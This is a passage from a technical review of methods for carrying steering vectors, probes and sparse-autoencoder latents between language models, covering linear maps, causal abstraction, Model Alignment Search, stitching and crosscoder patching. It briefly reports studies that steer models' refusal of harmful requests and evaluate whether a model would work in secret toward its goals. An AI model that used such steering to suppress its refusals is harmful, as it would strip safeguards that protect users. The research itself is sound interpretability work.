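A steering direction is a displacement. Moving A's vector by $\alpha d^A$ moves the prediction for B by

$$\big[M(h^A + \alpha d^A) + b\big] - \big[M h^A + b\big] = \alpha M d^A.$$

The offset cancels, so the carried direction is $M d^A$. Researchers usually rescale it to length 1 and choose the dose in B separately.

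A probe turns an activation vector into a score, $w^A \cdot h^A$. To compute that score from B's activations, we write A's vector in terms of B's:

$$w^A \cdot h^A \approx w^A \cdot (N h^B + b') = (N^\top w^A) \cdot h^B + w^A \cdot b'.$$

The carried probe is therefore $N^\top w^A$, where $N$ is the reverse map. The last term is the same for every text, so it doesn't change which texts score higher.

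Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, apply both rules to transfer a whole SAE. They transfer each latent's encoder direction as they would a probe, and its decoder direction as they would a steering direction. The new latent fires in B when the old one would have fired on the translated activation, and it adds the translated decoder direction to B's activations.

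The two rules can give very different vectors. For example, suppose two models have two-dimensional activations, and $M$ doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, while $N$ undoes this. The direction (1, 1) becomes (2, 0.5) under the steering rule and (0.5, 2) under the probe rule, and the cosine between these vectors is 0.47. As a probe, (1, 1) gives equal weight to A's two coordinates. If we carried it to the other model by the steering rule, it would give A's first coordinate 16 times as much weight as the second.

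Sadeghi and Becker checked this with their LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma models. Probes carried into Gemma kept 86% to 91% of the above-chance performance of Gemma's own probes under the probe rule, but −10% to 17% under the steering rule. Steering directions carried out of Gemma had 62% to 81% of the native effect under the steering rule, but −13% to 7% under the probe rule. A researcher who used the wrong rule would have concluded that Gemma shares almost nothing with the other two models.

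Another easy mistake is to include the offset. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, write the carried vector as the matrix times the steering vector plus the offset, although the offset should cancel. If the offset were three times as long as the correctly carried vector and perpendicular to it, the sum would have a cosine of only 0.32 with the correct direction. The carried vectors for two unrelated concepts would also have a cosine of about 0.9 with each other, because both would consist mostly of the offset. Their carried vectors worked well, so their offset was perhaps small.

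### Kinds of map

**Ridge regression** chooses the matrix and offset that best predict B's activations, with a penalty on large entries:

$$\min_{M,\,b}\; \sum_x \|h^B(x) - M h^A(x) - b\|^2 + \beta \|M\|^2.$$

Sadeghi and Becker fitted such maps on 12,800 passages from Wikipedia and chose $\beta$ on 3,200 others. They used only the last token of each passage, so the models could have different tokenizers. Chen and colleagues trained their two maps together and added a penalty for when the maps failed to invert each other.

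Without the penalty $\beta$, we can say exactly what the steering rule does. Let $\Sigma_A$ be the covariance of A's activations, and write the direction as $d^A = \Sigma_A w$. Then

$$M d^A = \mathrm{Cov}(h^B, h^A)\,\Sigma_A^{-1}\,\Sigma_A w = \mathrm{Cov}(h^B,\; w \cdot h^A).$$

The carried direction is whatever in B rises and falls with the score $w \cdot h^A$ on the fitting text. The map is therefore only evidence of correlation, and the causal evidence comes from the steering run in B. The formula also implies that a map can't reliably carry a concept that hardly varies in the fitting text.

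The opposite problem arises if the map is fitted on the labelled examples that defined the steering vector. A flexible enough map will then send A's average for each class to B's average for that class, so the carried direction becomes B's native one. It would steer well, but would be little evidence of a general correspondence between the two spaces. Sadeghi and Becker avoided this by fitting the maps on text without concept labels.

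**Orthogonal Procrustes** allows only a rotation, possibly with a reflection. The map is $Q = U V^\top$, where $U S V^\top$ is the singular value decomposition of the centred activations' cross-covariance, $\sum_x h^B (h^A)^\top$. For models of different widths, it preserves lengths and angles within the subspace it matches. Its transpose serves as the reverse map, so the two transfer rules give the same vector. Sadeghi and Becker used it only for probes. It did about as well as ridge regression for ten of their twelve combinations of model pair and concept, but clearly worse for sentiment probes carried into Gemma (57% and 76%, compared with 86% and 91% for ridge regression).

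*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) gives a reason to take rotations seriously as maps between models. Most language models rescale the stream vector to a standard length before each layer uses it. Rotating the space leaves that step unchanged, but stretching it along some axes changes the step in a way that later weights can't undo. The angles between a model's directions are therefore not arbitrary, and it makes sense to ask whether two models' angles agree. Murphy and Brostow acknowledge that this doesn't explain why they should agree. They cite McCann's *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) among the work that extends angle-preserving maps to models with the same architecture but different random seeds.

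**Unembedding-based maps** need no activations. A language model computes each token's logit by comparing the final residual stream with that token's unembedding vector. If two models share many tokens, a researcher can fit a map from A's unembedding vectors to B's and apply it to directions in earlier layers. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee et al., 2025) belongs to this line of work, and Chen and colleagues describe it as transferring steering vectors with linear maps between the final residual streams.

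An unembedding vector is a readout, so a map between two models' unembedding vectors estimates the probe rule. That rule suits steering directions only if the two spaces differ by roughly a rotation. The map also describes the last layer, which may arrange features differently from the steered layer.

**A crosscoder** offers a route through paired latents. The researcher writes A's direction as a sum of A's decoder directions and replaces each with its partner:

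$$d^A \approx \sum_i c_i\, d_i^A \quad\longrightarrow\quad \sum_i c_i\, d_i^B.$$

For a single latent, the corresponding direction in model B is B's half of the pair. Other directions don't have a unique counterpart in B. The dictionary has more directions than the space has dimensions, so many sets of coefficients rebuild the same vector. Allowing only a few nonzero coefficients narrows the choice. Jiralerspong and Bricken also carried persona vectors, which are directions for character traits, from Llama to Qwen.

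Bello and colleagues fitted a map from the latent activations of an SAE for Gemma-2-2B to the activations of Gemma-2-9B, which gives each latent its own direction in the larger model. For three hand-picked latents (capital letters, dogs and French), these directions steered the larger model more effectively than directions obtained from a map between the two models' activations.

A **nonlinear map** doesn't turn a steering direction in A into a single direction in B. The displacement in B is $T(h^A + \alpha d^A) - T(h^A)$, which depends on the starting vector $h^A$ and doesn't grow in proportion to the dose $\alpha$. Oozeer and colleagues' 2025 paper *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* mainly uses a nonlinear map. According to Bello and colleagues, the paper reports mixed or negative results for affine maps and trains the map on the same data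 that define the steering vectors. If so, the objection above about labelled fitting text applies to its successes.

### Pairing the layers

A map connects one layer of A to one layer of B, so the experimenter has to choose both layers. The simplest rule is to pick layers at the same relative depth. Sadeghi and Becker chose a depth of about 44% in advance, which gave layer 14 of 32 in LLaMA and Qwen and layer 21 of 48 in Gemma. Murphy and Brostow compared language models at 53% and 87% of their depth.

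Chen and colleagues chose a layer in the smaller model and paired it with the layer in the larger model whose activations had the highest SVCCA score with it. This paired layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B with layer 33 of Gemma-2-9B, at nearly the same relative depth. But it paired layer 6 of GPT-2 small, halfway through the model, with layer 10 of the 24 in GPT-2 medium, which is less than halfway.

Neither rule accounts for whether steering works at the chosen layers. Choosing by similarity score could lead to layer 27 of Gemma, where even the native truthfulness direction hardly works, and the carried direction would then fail for reasons unrelated to the match. For a test on refusals, Bello and colleagues first looked for a layer in each model where native steering worked, then fitted a map between the two layers.

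That order seems best. If several layers of B can be steered natively, the researcher can choose the one where the map best predicts activations on new text. Choosing the layer where the carried direction has the largest effect would bias the measured effect upwards, unless the researcher chooses the layer on one set of prompts and measures the effect on another.

### Carrying directions within a model family

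Chen and colleagues tested whether steering vectors that switch the language of a model's answers transfer between Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each of 20 European languages, the steering vector was the average activation on text in that language minus the average on English text. They set the residual stream's component along this vector to its average value on text in the target language while the model answered 163 English prompts that didn't ask for another language. An automatic detector identified the language of each answer. Without steering, at most 1% of the answers were in the target language.

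When they moved a vector to another model, they recalculated that average value there. Only the direction came from the original model, so the result doesn't show whether steering strengths also transfer.

| Share of answers in the target language | Native, 2B | Carried from 9B to 2B | Native, 9B | Carried from 2B to 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 79% | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 74% | 69% | 80% | 69% |
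| French | 83% | 77% | 9% | 69% |
| Italian | 69% | 60% | 7% | 56% |
| Swedish | 69% | 48% | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 85% | 48% | 87% | 4% |
| Hungarian | 72% | 6% | 2% | 1% |
| Latvian | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The German and Spanish directions transfer almost perfectly both ways between the models. The French and Italian results show that a transferred direction can work better than a model's own. The 9B model's own French vector hardly worked, but the one from the smaller model produced French 69% of the time. The 9B model can therefore be steered into French at that layer, so its own vector, or the dose used with it, must have been poor.

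Cases like these distort averages. Over all 20 languages, carried vectors averaged 29% in the 2B model and native vectors averaged 54%. In the 9B model, the averages were 22% and 32%. The gap looks smaller in the 9B model mostly because its native vectors failed for French, Italian, Dutch and Portuguese. Without those four languages, the 9B averages are 13% for carried vectors and 37% for native ones.

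The failures have more than one cause. The 9B model's Latvian vector didn't work even in that model, so there was no reason to expect it to work in another. For Greek, both models' own vectors worked very well, yet the carried one reached only 4% in the larger model. Chen and colleagues trained the maps on OpenWebText, a collection of mostly English web pages, and found that vectors for languages common in it tended to carry over better. We would expect this from the covariance formula, and it makes the map the most likely cause of the Greek failure.

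Chen and colleagues got weaker results when they carried vectors for following format instructions between instruction-tuned versions of the same models. Carried vectors never beat native ones, and those carried from the small model were generally poor. They suspect that the map had never been trained on the special tokens that mark turns in a chat, which come just before the position where they computed these vectors. Some instructions also had only about ten example pairs.

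Chen and colleagues also tested a much more specific function. A latent in GPT-2 small appeared to switch off an attention head. When they removed the latent's contribution to the head's input, the head attended less to the first token, which is where heads often attend when they are inactive. After they carried the latent into GPT-2 medium, it evidently kept this function and gained another: removing it lowered one head's attention to the first token but raised another's, a result they call somewhat mysterious.

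Bello and colleagues studied the same pair of sizes and fitted maps for the base models on ten million tokens. In the refusal test, they steered the instruction-tuned models with the difference between average activations on harmless and harmful requests, then had GPT-4.1 judge the answers to harmful requests. They report that carried vectors had the same effect as native ones in both directions. With only 15 answers at each dose, the test could have detected only a large difference.

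They also used a set of multiple-choice tasks, including questions about whether the model would work in secret to reach its goals. At each dose, they steered the 9B model once with its native vector and once with the vector from the 2B model, then correlated the two runs' preferences between the two answers across questions. The correlations were high for most tasks, but this measure can overstate how similar the vectors' effects are. Because the same model answers the same questions in both runs, the correlation is exactly 1 at a dose of zero and stays high at small doses even if the two vectors do unrelated things. Correlating the changes from the unsteered model would have been a fairer test.

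### Held-out words across families

Murphy and Brostow measured changes, and did so between models from different developers. They start from what they call the Jacobian lens. Let $J$ be the matrix that describes how the final stream vector responds to small changes at a chosen layer, averaged over many contexts, and let $u_t$ be the unembedding vector of word $t$. The word's vector at that layer is

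$$v_t = J^\top u_t,$$

the direction that most increases the word's logit on average. Every word in the vocabulary gets such a vector without any labelled examples.

They took 17 base models from the Pythia, Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families and formed 56 ordered pairs, each with two models of similar size from different families. For each pair, they fitted a map on the vectors of 6,000 words. They then used the map to carry over the vectors of 300 other words, none of which shared a stem with the first 6,000, and steered the receiving model with them.

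Murphy and Brostow measured the pattern of side effects. For example, steering towards "dog" should also raise "puppy" more than "carburetor". They recorded the changes for 2,499 words other than the target, subtracted the averages for each steering vector and each word, and calculated the rank correlation with the changes that the receiving model's own vector caused.

| How the direction reached the receiving model | Correlation at 53% of depth | Correlation at 87% of depth |
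|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Rotation, with rescaling for each model's own covariance | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Rotation | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Linear map between unembedding vectors | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Rotation fitted on shuffled word pairs | 0 or below | 0 or below |

The shuffled map is a good control because it keeps the whole procedure except the correspondence between words. Since it produces no similarity, the similarity seen with the real map can't come from a general property of carried vectors. The second row suggests that ridge regression outperforms a pure rotation by stretching some axes. The unembedding map did reasonably well at these depths but scored only 0.44 to 0.48 at 20% to 33% of the depth, where the rotation scored about 0.85.

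Murphy and Brostow say the rotation recovers 92% of the steering effect of the best linear map. That figure is the ratio of the first and third rows, so it compares two carried directions with each other, not with the native direction.

The table probably also overstates how alike the models are. Both vectors in each comparison steer the same model, so any quirks of its later layers appear in both patterns. When Murphy and Brostow steered each model with its own vectors and compared the side effects, the agreement was only 0.44 to 0.45. Steering each model with its own vector is therefore a stricter test of shared effects than carrying a direction from one model into another.

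A correlation also doesn't measure the strength of an effect, which can drop sharply when a vector is carried between models. A further experiment tested vectors carried between language models and image classifiers that had never been trained on text. All 437 pairs showed an effect in the right direction, whichever way the vectors were carried. But the carried vectors had only 20% to 23% of the effect of native ones, and about two thirds of that effect also went to related classes. The maps evidently found the right group of related classes more often than the exact class.

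### Comparing carried probes with carried steering directions

Sadeghi and Becker tested whether probes for reading a concept transfer between models better than steering directions for changing it. They carried probes and steering directions for truthfulness and sentiment between all three of their models, using a separate rule for each type, and divided each result by the result from the receiving model's own direction. For steering, they used the mean difference and compared effects at the same side effect $K$ on neutral text. For probes, they used the AUROC minus 0.5, so that guessing scores zero.

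The table also gives the map's $R^2$, the share of the variance in B's activations that it predicts on new text.

| Concept | From → to | $R^2$, neutral text | $R^2$, concept texts | Probe performance kept | Steering effect kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | LLaMA → Qwen | 0.56 | 0.16 | 81% | 64% |
| | LLaMA → Gemma | 0.70 | 0.26 | 89% | 44% |
| | Qwen → LLaMA | 0.50 | 0.14 | 83% | 54% |
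| | Qwen → Gemma | 0.69 | 0.25 | 88% | 53% |
| | Gemma → LLaMA | 0.48 | 0.15 | 91% | 62% |
| | Gemma → Qwen | 0.53 | 0.13 | 89% | 69% |
| Sentiment | LLaMA → Qwen | 0.56 | 0.33 | 89% | 93% |
| | LLaMA → Gemma | 0.70 | 0.47 | 86% | 72% |
| | Qwen → LLaMA | 0.50 | 0.24 | 91% | 65% |
| | Qwen → Gemma | 0.69 | 0.37 | 91% | 70% |
| | Gemma → LLaMA | 0.48 | 0.23 | 91% | 70% |
| | Gemma → Qwen | 0.53 | 0.28 | 91% | 81% |

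Carried probes kept 81% to 91% of their performance, and carried steering directions kept 44% to 93% of their effect. The steering percentage was lower than the probe percentage in 11 of the 12 rows. The exception was sentiment carried from LLaMA to Qwen.

This is weak support for a difference under the rule Sadeghi and Becker set in advance, which counted 80% or more as strong sharing and less than 50% as weak sharing. Only truthfulness from LLaMA to Gemma had a strongly shared probe but a weakly shared steering direction. Two sentiment rows, LLaMA to Qwen and Gemma to Qwen, counted as sharing both. The other nine rows were inconclusive, mostly because their steering figures fell between the thresholds. Sadeghi and Becker therefore call the result a descriptive tendency.

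The two percentages also measure different things. AUROC can't exceed 1, and the native probes score 0.96 to 0.98, so a carried probe can lose a lot of the separation between the two classes without losing much AUROC. A better scale is $d'$, the distance between the classes' average scores in standard deviations. Suppose a native probe has an AUROC of 0.97, which corresponds to a $d'$ of about 2.7 if the scores follow normal distributions. A carried probe with a third less separation would still have an AUROC of about 0.90, or 84% of the native probe's above-chance performance. On the $d'$ scale, the carried probes kept 65% to 79% of the native separation, and the steering percentage was lower than the probe percentage in 9 of the 12 rows, including all six for truthfulness.

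These twelve results are also not independent, because they come from three models and one peculiar model affects eight of the rows. Sadeghi and Becker found the same tendency for a third concept, whether the model can answer a question. Carried probes kept 89% to 96% of their performance, but carried steering directions had only 30% to 79% of the native effect on how often the model declined to answer questions it would otherwise have got wrong.

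How much steering carries over also depends on which direction the researcher carries. Sadeghi and Becker tried directions partway between the best probe and the mean difference. For sentiment, one of these had 79% to 120% of the effect of the receiving model's own mean difference. That comparison overstates how well the direction transfers, because the receiving model's own intermediate directions steer sentiment better than its mean difference does. The carried direction had 63% to 85% of the effect of the receiving model's own direction of the same type.

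### How much of the loss comes from the map

The maps predicted 48% to 70% of the variance on neutral text, but only 13% to 47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. Sadeghi and Becker acknowledge that errors in the maps may therefore cause part of the lost steering effect, so they do not conclude that any pair of models shares neither role.

Their table only partly supports this explanation. Sentiment texts have the higher $R^2$, and sentiment directions kept more of their effect, 75% on average compared with 58% for truthfulness. But among the truthfulness rows, the two maps into Gemma have the highest $R^2$ and the lowest steering figures, while the map from Gemma to Qwen has the lowest $R^2$ and the highest steering figure. $R^2$ averages over thousands of dimensions, so it may be a poor measure of fit along the one direction that matters.

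Map errors may also hurt steering more than probing. A carried probe can include irrelevant components and still work nearly as well, provided that they don't vary much or obscure the difference between the classes. An irrelevant component of a steering direction can disturb unrelated text, which forces a smaller dose to keep side effects within the allowed limit. If map errors do hurt steering more, probes would transfer somewhat better than steering directions even between two models that use the concept identically.

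The angle between the carried and native directions can be a misleading check on the map. In ten of the twelve rows, the carried mean difference was closer to the native one than chance would explain, with cosines of 0.53 to 0.81. For sentiment carried into Gemma, the cosines were −0.17 and −0.02, no better than with shuffled labels, but those two directions still had 72% and 70% of the native effect. Gemma's own mean difference for sentiment hardly separates positive from negative reviews, so most of its length probably has nothing to do with sentiment, and a carried direction can steer without matching that part.

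A round trip is more informative. The researcher maps A's direction into B with $M$ and back with $N$, then steers A with the result, $N M d^A$. Only A's layers respond to the steering, so any loss of effect relative to $d^A$ has to come from the maps. A good result doesn't show that the maps are accurate, since $N$ may have learned to undo a mistake in $M$. This is a particular risk with maps trained to invert each other, like those of Chen and colleagues.

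The researcher can also refit the map on unlabelled text in which the concept varies more, such as ordinary reviews for sentiment or Greek web pages for Greek, leaving out the prompts and labelled examples. If the carried direction's effect grows as the map improves, the map caused at least part of the earlier loss. If the effect levels off below that of the native direction while the map keeps improving, a real difference between the models is the more likely explanation.

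## Exchanging activations between models

When researchers steer model B with a direction from model A, they choose the steering strength themselves. In a stricter test, the strength comes from A too. Researchers replace a feature's value in a run of B with the value its counterpart has in a run of A, then check whether B behaves as the new value predicts. Suppose both models count objects, and A has counted five when B has counted two. If the features match, B should continue after the replacement as though it had counted five.

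A swap has to make B produce a particular output, whereas steering only has to push B's output in the right direction. The swap also removes B's own value, so B can't keep using it unless it holds a second copy elsewhere.

### Predicting the result of a swap

To make a prediction for the test, we need a hypothesis about what the feature's value stands for. Causal abstraction is a theory of when such a hypothesis is right. The hypothesis is a small algorithm with named variables, such as "count the objects, then write one response for each". The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if setting a variable in the algorithm always leads to the same output as making the corresponding change inside the network. This is the commuting diagram from earlier, with an algorithm in place of one of the networks.

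Researchers usually test this with interchange interventions, which here move part of the network's state from a source run into a base run. The algorithm predicts what the network should now do. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps for which the prediction comes true:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{\text{swaps after which the network gives the predicted output}}{\text{all swaps}}.$$

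Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a small example. A network has to say whether two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are both 1. It has two neurons,

$$h_1 = 0.94\,x_1 - 0.34\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2,$$

and answers "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ is above 1.8. The sum is 1.88 when both inputs are 1 and at most 1.28 otherwise, so the network is always right.

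One hypothesis is that $h_1$ stores the first input and $h_2$ the second. To test it, we can take $h_1$ from a run on (1, 1) and put it into a run on (0, 1). The algorithm predicts "true" because both inputs should now count as 1. But the new sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the network outputs "false".

The network stores the two inputs separately, but not in separate neurons. If we rotate its state by −20°, the two coordinates become exactly $x_1$ and $x_2$, and every swap works. Geiger and colleagues introduce distributed alignment search (DAS), which finds such rotations automatically. It freezes the network and adjusts the rotation by gradient descent to make the swaps give the predicted outputs as often as possible. They tried it on a network that judges whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. DAS found subspaces for the two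 equality relations with an IIA of 100%, while groups of individual neurons reached at most 73%.

An IIA means little without a baseline. In the two-neuron example, swapping $h_1$ gives the predicted output for 15 of the 16 combinations of base and source, an IIA of 94%, even though the hypothesis about $h_1$ is wrong. Making no swap would already score 75%, because the hypothesis predicts no change in the output for 12 of the 16 combinations.

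The search can also inflate the score. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks that performed at chance on the task. DAS failed in small networks, but the IIA rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input, because DAS had more random structure to search. Replacing one model with an untrained one is therefore a useful control when learning an alignment between two models.

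A perfect IIA also may not show how a model stores the variable. In BERT, an older language model, DAS found a subspace that behaved exactly like a yes-or-no variable for whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". But the subspace split almost perfectly into two parts, each holding the identity of one of the words, so BERT was apparently storing the two words there rather than the relation between them.

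### How Model Alignment Search works

*Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) extends DAS to two networks. The method, MAS, learns one matrix for each model, $Q_A$ and $Q_B$, each of which is a rotation (possibly with a reflection) multiplied by a single number. This restriction matters because a sufficiently flexible nonlinear map could align almost any two networks. After the rotation, the first $k$ coordinates of each model are the shared subspace, and the rest hold whatever the models don't have in common or don't use.

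The procedure has six steps:

1. Run A on a source text up to some position and record its state $h^A$. Run B on a different text and record $h^B$.
2. Rotate both states, which gives $Q_A h^A$ and $Q_B h^B$.
3. Replace the first $k$ coordinates of B's rotated state with A's, and rotate back:

$$h^B \leftarrow Q_B^{-1}\big[(I - D)\,Q_B h^B + D\,Q_A h^A\big].$$

4. Let B continue from the altered state, and compare its output with the prediction.
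5. Do the same from B to A, from A to A and from B to B, and adjust both matrices to reduce the average error over all four directions.
6. Freeze the matrices, calculate the IIA for each direction on new pairs of texts, and report the lowest.

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, and $D$ keeps the first $k$ coordinates and sets the others to zero. If the models have different widths, the researcher pads $D$ with zeros or removes rows so that the dimensions fit.

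The prediction in step 4 depends on what the researcher wants to compare. If they want to compare everything that the two models use, the prediction is that B produces what A would have produced. If they want to compare one variable, such as the count, they use an algorithm to work out what B should do if only that variable had A's value.

The swaps within each model help keep irrelevant activity out of the shared subspace. If the subspace consisted of coordinates that A's later layers don't use, moving their values from one run of A to another would change nothing, and the prediction would fail. The swap from B to A also tests whether A's later layers use these coordinates.

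Reporting the lowest score makes the test strict. Suppose that the IIA is 99% within each model, 98% from A to B and 40% from B to A. The MAS result would be 40%, while a test in only one direction could give 98%. Publishing all four numbers is still useful, because a low score within one model would mean that the method doesn't work in that model, and would not be evidence about the match between the models.

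### Networks that look alike but do not swap

Most of Grant's experiments use small networks that count. In the main task, a sequence contains one to twenty objects followed by a trigger, and the network must then write one response for each object and stop. For example, if the source network has processed five objects and the receiving network two, and one more object follows the swap, the receiving network should write six responses. A trial counts as correct only if the network gets every predictable token right. A network unaffected by the swap would therefore pass only when the two counts happened to match, so the baseline is low.

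Grant compared gated recurrent units (GRUs) with two-layer transformers. A GRU reads one token at a time and carries a single state vector forward, so that vector must hold all the information the network keeps about the sequence. Transformers can also access earlier tokens.

Swaps worked well between GRUs trained from different random seeds, but not between GRUs and transformers. Yet two common correlational measures, centred kernel alignment (CKA) and representational similarity analysis (RSA), suggested that the hidden states of GRUs and transformers were similar. Both measures compare the pattern of similarities among inputs in one network with the pattern in the other, without intervening on either network.

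Grant attributes the failure to how the transformers solve the task. Earlier work had found that they recompute the count at every step from the tokens already in the sequence. So a count swapped in at one position doesn't persist, because the transformer counts the original objects again at the next step. CKA and RSA can't detect this, since both networks' states vary with the count.

The models differ in whether later steps depend on the one state that was swapped. This doesn't mean that the transformer represents the count differently at that position. By the same reasoning, moving a count between two runs of the transformer should also fail, and a failure within one of the models would be enough to lower the reported score. For such cases, Grant has a variant called stepwise MAS that swaps the states at every position from the start of the sequence up to a chosen point.

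Correlational measures can also understate similarity. RSA gave a low score to the input embeddings of two GRUs that differed only in their random seed, even though swaps between the embeddings worked. The low score was partly an artefact of using rank correlation. With Pearson correlation, it rose to near its maximum.

### Number representations that differ by task

MAS can also compare a single variable across tasks. Grant trained more GRUs on variations of the counting task, including one where the number of responses had to be the count modulo 4 and another where it had to be the count rounded to the nearest multiple of 3. DAS could align each kind of GRU with an algorithm that uses a single number. But when Grant swapped that number between GRUs trained on different tasks, the scores were lower than those DAS had achieved within each network. Grant concludes that the networks represent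 numbers differently depending on the task.

Missing information could explain some of this. A GRU that only needs the count modulo 4 could store 1 and 5 as the same state, and no rotation could then recover the full count that another GRU needs. DAS wouldn't reveal this, because both counts lead to the same behaviour in the modulo task. The rounding task is better evidence, because one more object can change the rounded total, so the network has to keep the exact count while objects are still arriving.

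Grant trained GRUs on chains of additions and subtractions, in which the network has to track how many operations remain (at most 10) and the running total (0 to 20). The count from the counting task could stand in for the number of remaining operations, but it was less interchangeable with the running total. Restricting the running total to values from 1 to 10, the same range as the remaining operations, raised its score a great deal, though it stayed below the score for remaining operations. Much of the difference therefore came from the range, and the rest fits Grant's suggestion that the networks use one kind of representation for counting step by step and another for arithmetic.

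These comparisons use very small networks, mostly with two seeds per task. They show that the method can distinguish representations of number that one might expect to be the same, but they don't show how often such representations differ in language models.

### Toxic and nontoxic versions of one model

For a more practical test, Grant fine-tuned copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small language model, to produce either toxic or nontoxic text, with three seeds of each. Each copy then continued a set of 32-token prompts, half of them toxic. Grant used stepwise MAS to move states between copies and measured how often the receiving copy predicted the tokens the source copy had written.

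Toxic models scored higher with one another than with nontoxic models, but nontoxic models did not score significantly higher with one another than with toxic ones. Grant proposes diagnosing a new model by comparing it with models already known to be toxic or nontoxic. Based on these results, only the toxic reference models would be of much use.

The difference may not come entirely from the swapped states. After the swap, the receiving model apparently predicted each token of the source model's continuation with the earlier tokens as input. A toxic model might predict another toxic model's text relatively well from the words alone. Running the receiving model on the same continuations without a swap would show how much the swapped states contribute to the score.

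### Why a one-way stitch proves less

Model stitching is an older way to exchange activations. The researcher learns a map $T$ from A's state to B's, substitutes $T(h^A)$ for B's state, and checks whether B's later layers still do the task. Unlike MAS, stitching replaces B's whole state, and it usually tests only one direction.

Grant gives an algebraic argument that a stitch can use parts of A's state that A itself ignores. Let $W$ be the matrix of the stitch, and write both states in their rotated coordinates, $z^A = Q_A h^A$ and $z^B = Q_B h^B$. If the stitch works perfectly, $W h^A = h^B$, so

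$$z^B = Q_B W Q_A^{-1} z^A = X z^A.$$

Suppose for simplicity that B uses only its first coordinate. The stitch has to supply

$$z^B_1 = \sum_k X_{1k}\, z^A_k.$$

The sum includes all of A's coordinates, and training doesn't stop $X$ from putting its weight on coordinates that have no effect in A.

For example, suppose that A has to distinguish the counts 0, 1, 2 and 3, and that its state has two coordinates. The first encodes the counts as 0, 2, 1 and 3, and A's later layers read only this coordinate. The second encodes them as 0, 1, 2 and 3, but it is left over from an earlier layer and nothing reads it. B's later layers need the counts in their ordinary order. A linear stitch can copy A's second coordinate into B, and B will perform perfectly, even though no linear function of the coordinate A uses could put the counts in that order. In the other direction, writing B's count into A's second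 coordinate doesn't change A's output, so MAS would detect the problem.

Overwriting B's whole state also makes the task easier. The stitch only has to output one vector that produces each behaviour, without reproducing the many ways B's own states for that behaviour may vary. In MAS, the transferred value has to work alongside whatever else is in B's state.

Grant compared the methods on pairs of GRUs trained on the main counting task. MAS and DAS could both fit the relevant information into as few as four dimensions, with similar scores. Stitching was nearly perfect even with a matrix of rank 2, which maps every state of A to a point on one plane in B's space. This is possible because a plane can hold a separate point for every count, but it doesn't imply that B's own states lie on such a plane. The scores are not quite comparable, since MAS is scored on its worst direction and stitching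 on the direction used in training. The result also doesn't show that the stitch used otherwise unused parts of A, because overwriting B's state could also explain it.

Another of Grant's experiments tests the one-way problem. When the behavioural training covered swaps from A to B but not from B to A, the resulting matrices worked poorly from B to A. Adding a training term that pulled A's altered states towards states recorded in A when it had the right count raised the B-to-A score above that of the other one-way methods, with full MAS as the upper limit. This could help with networks that researchers can record from but not alter, such as brains.

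Others have also found stitches too permissive. Grant reports that Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) successfully stitched together networks trained on notably different tasks. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) warns that a stitch trained on B's outputs can exploit irregularities in how the models make decisions. It adds that training the stitch to match B's activations at the stitching layer may be too strict, because this also penalises errors in directions that the later layers ignore. As a middle course, it proposes training the stitch so that B's later layers go through the same internal states as they would without it.

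A stitch may be enough for a researcher who only wants to know whether B can use information from A. MAS itself becomes a stitch, with the map $Q_B^{-1}Q_A$, if the aligned subspace covers the whole state. For large comparisons, MAS has fewer matrices to learn because it needs only one per model. Comparing ten models takes 10 matrices with MAS and 90 with stitches trained separately in each direction.

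### Patching a chat model with its base model's state

A model and its fine-tuned version start from the same weights, so researchers can exchange activations between them without learning a map. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) did this with Gemma-2-2B and its chat version. The researchers trained crosscoders on layer 13 of both models and looked for latents that belong only to the chat model.

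To test whether these latents matter, they took the base model's state, added the chat model's decoder directions for a set $S$ of latents, and ran the chat model's remaining layers on the result:

$$h = h^{\text{base}} + \sum_{j \in S} f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}}.$$

They then measured the KL divergence between this hybrid's predictions and the chat model's on 512 chat responses. A larger drop in divergence, compared with using the base model's state alone, means that the latents carry more of the difference between the models.

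Replacing the base model's version of every latent with the chat model's reduced the divergence by 59% over whole responses and by 78% over the first nine tokens measured, where the two models differ most. A smaller test used the 3,176 latents that seemed most specific to the chat model by relative decoder norm. The top half of these reduced the early divergence by 50%, and the bottom half reduced it by 6%.

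That result holds for a crosscoder that limits the number of active latents per batch of text. The exchange between models showed that ranking by norm was useless with the more common design, which penalises the size of activations and decoders. This penalty can shrink a latent's base decoder to zero even when the base model represents the concept, and researchers had therefore misclassified latents as specific to the chat model. Minder and colleagues corrected for this by measuring how well each latent also explains the base model's activations. The corrected ranking picked out latents nearly as effective as those from the other crosscoder.

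The crosscoders also missed a lot. Over whole responses, supplying only the part of the chat model's state that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct worked slightly better than supplying the reconstruction, although the reconstruction worked much better for the early tokens. Copying the chat model's complete state only at the special tokens that structure a conversation worked as well as adding the best half of the latents at every token.

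The experiment does not test whether two features match. It ran in only one direction and concerned latents thought to be absent from the base model. Minder and colleagues left the shared latents largely unexplored. The activations $f_j$ also came from an encoder that reads both models, so the added values already contained information from the chat model's run.

To test a shared latent $i$, a researcher could take its activation from model A alone on a text $x'$, and write that value into model B on a different text $x$:

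$$h^B(x) \leftarrow h^B(x) + \big(f_i^A(x') - f_i^B(x)\big)\, d_i^B.$$

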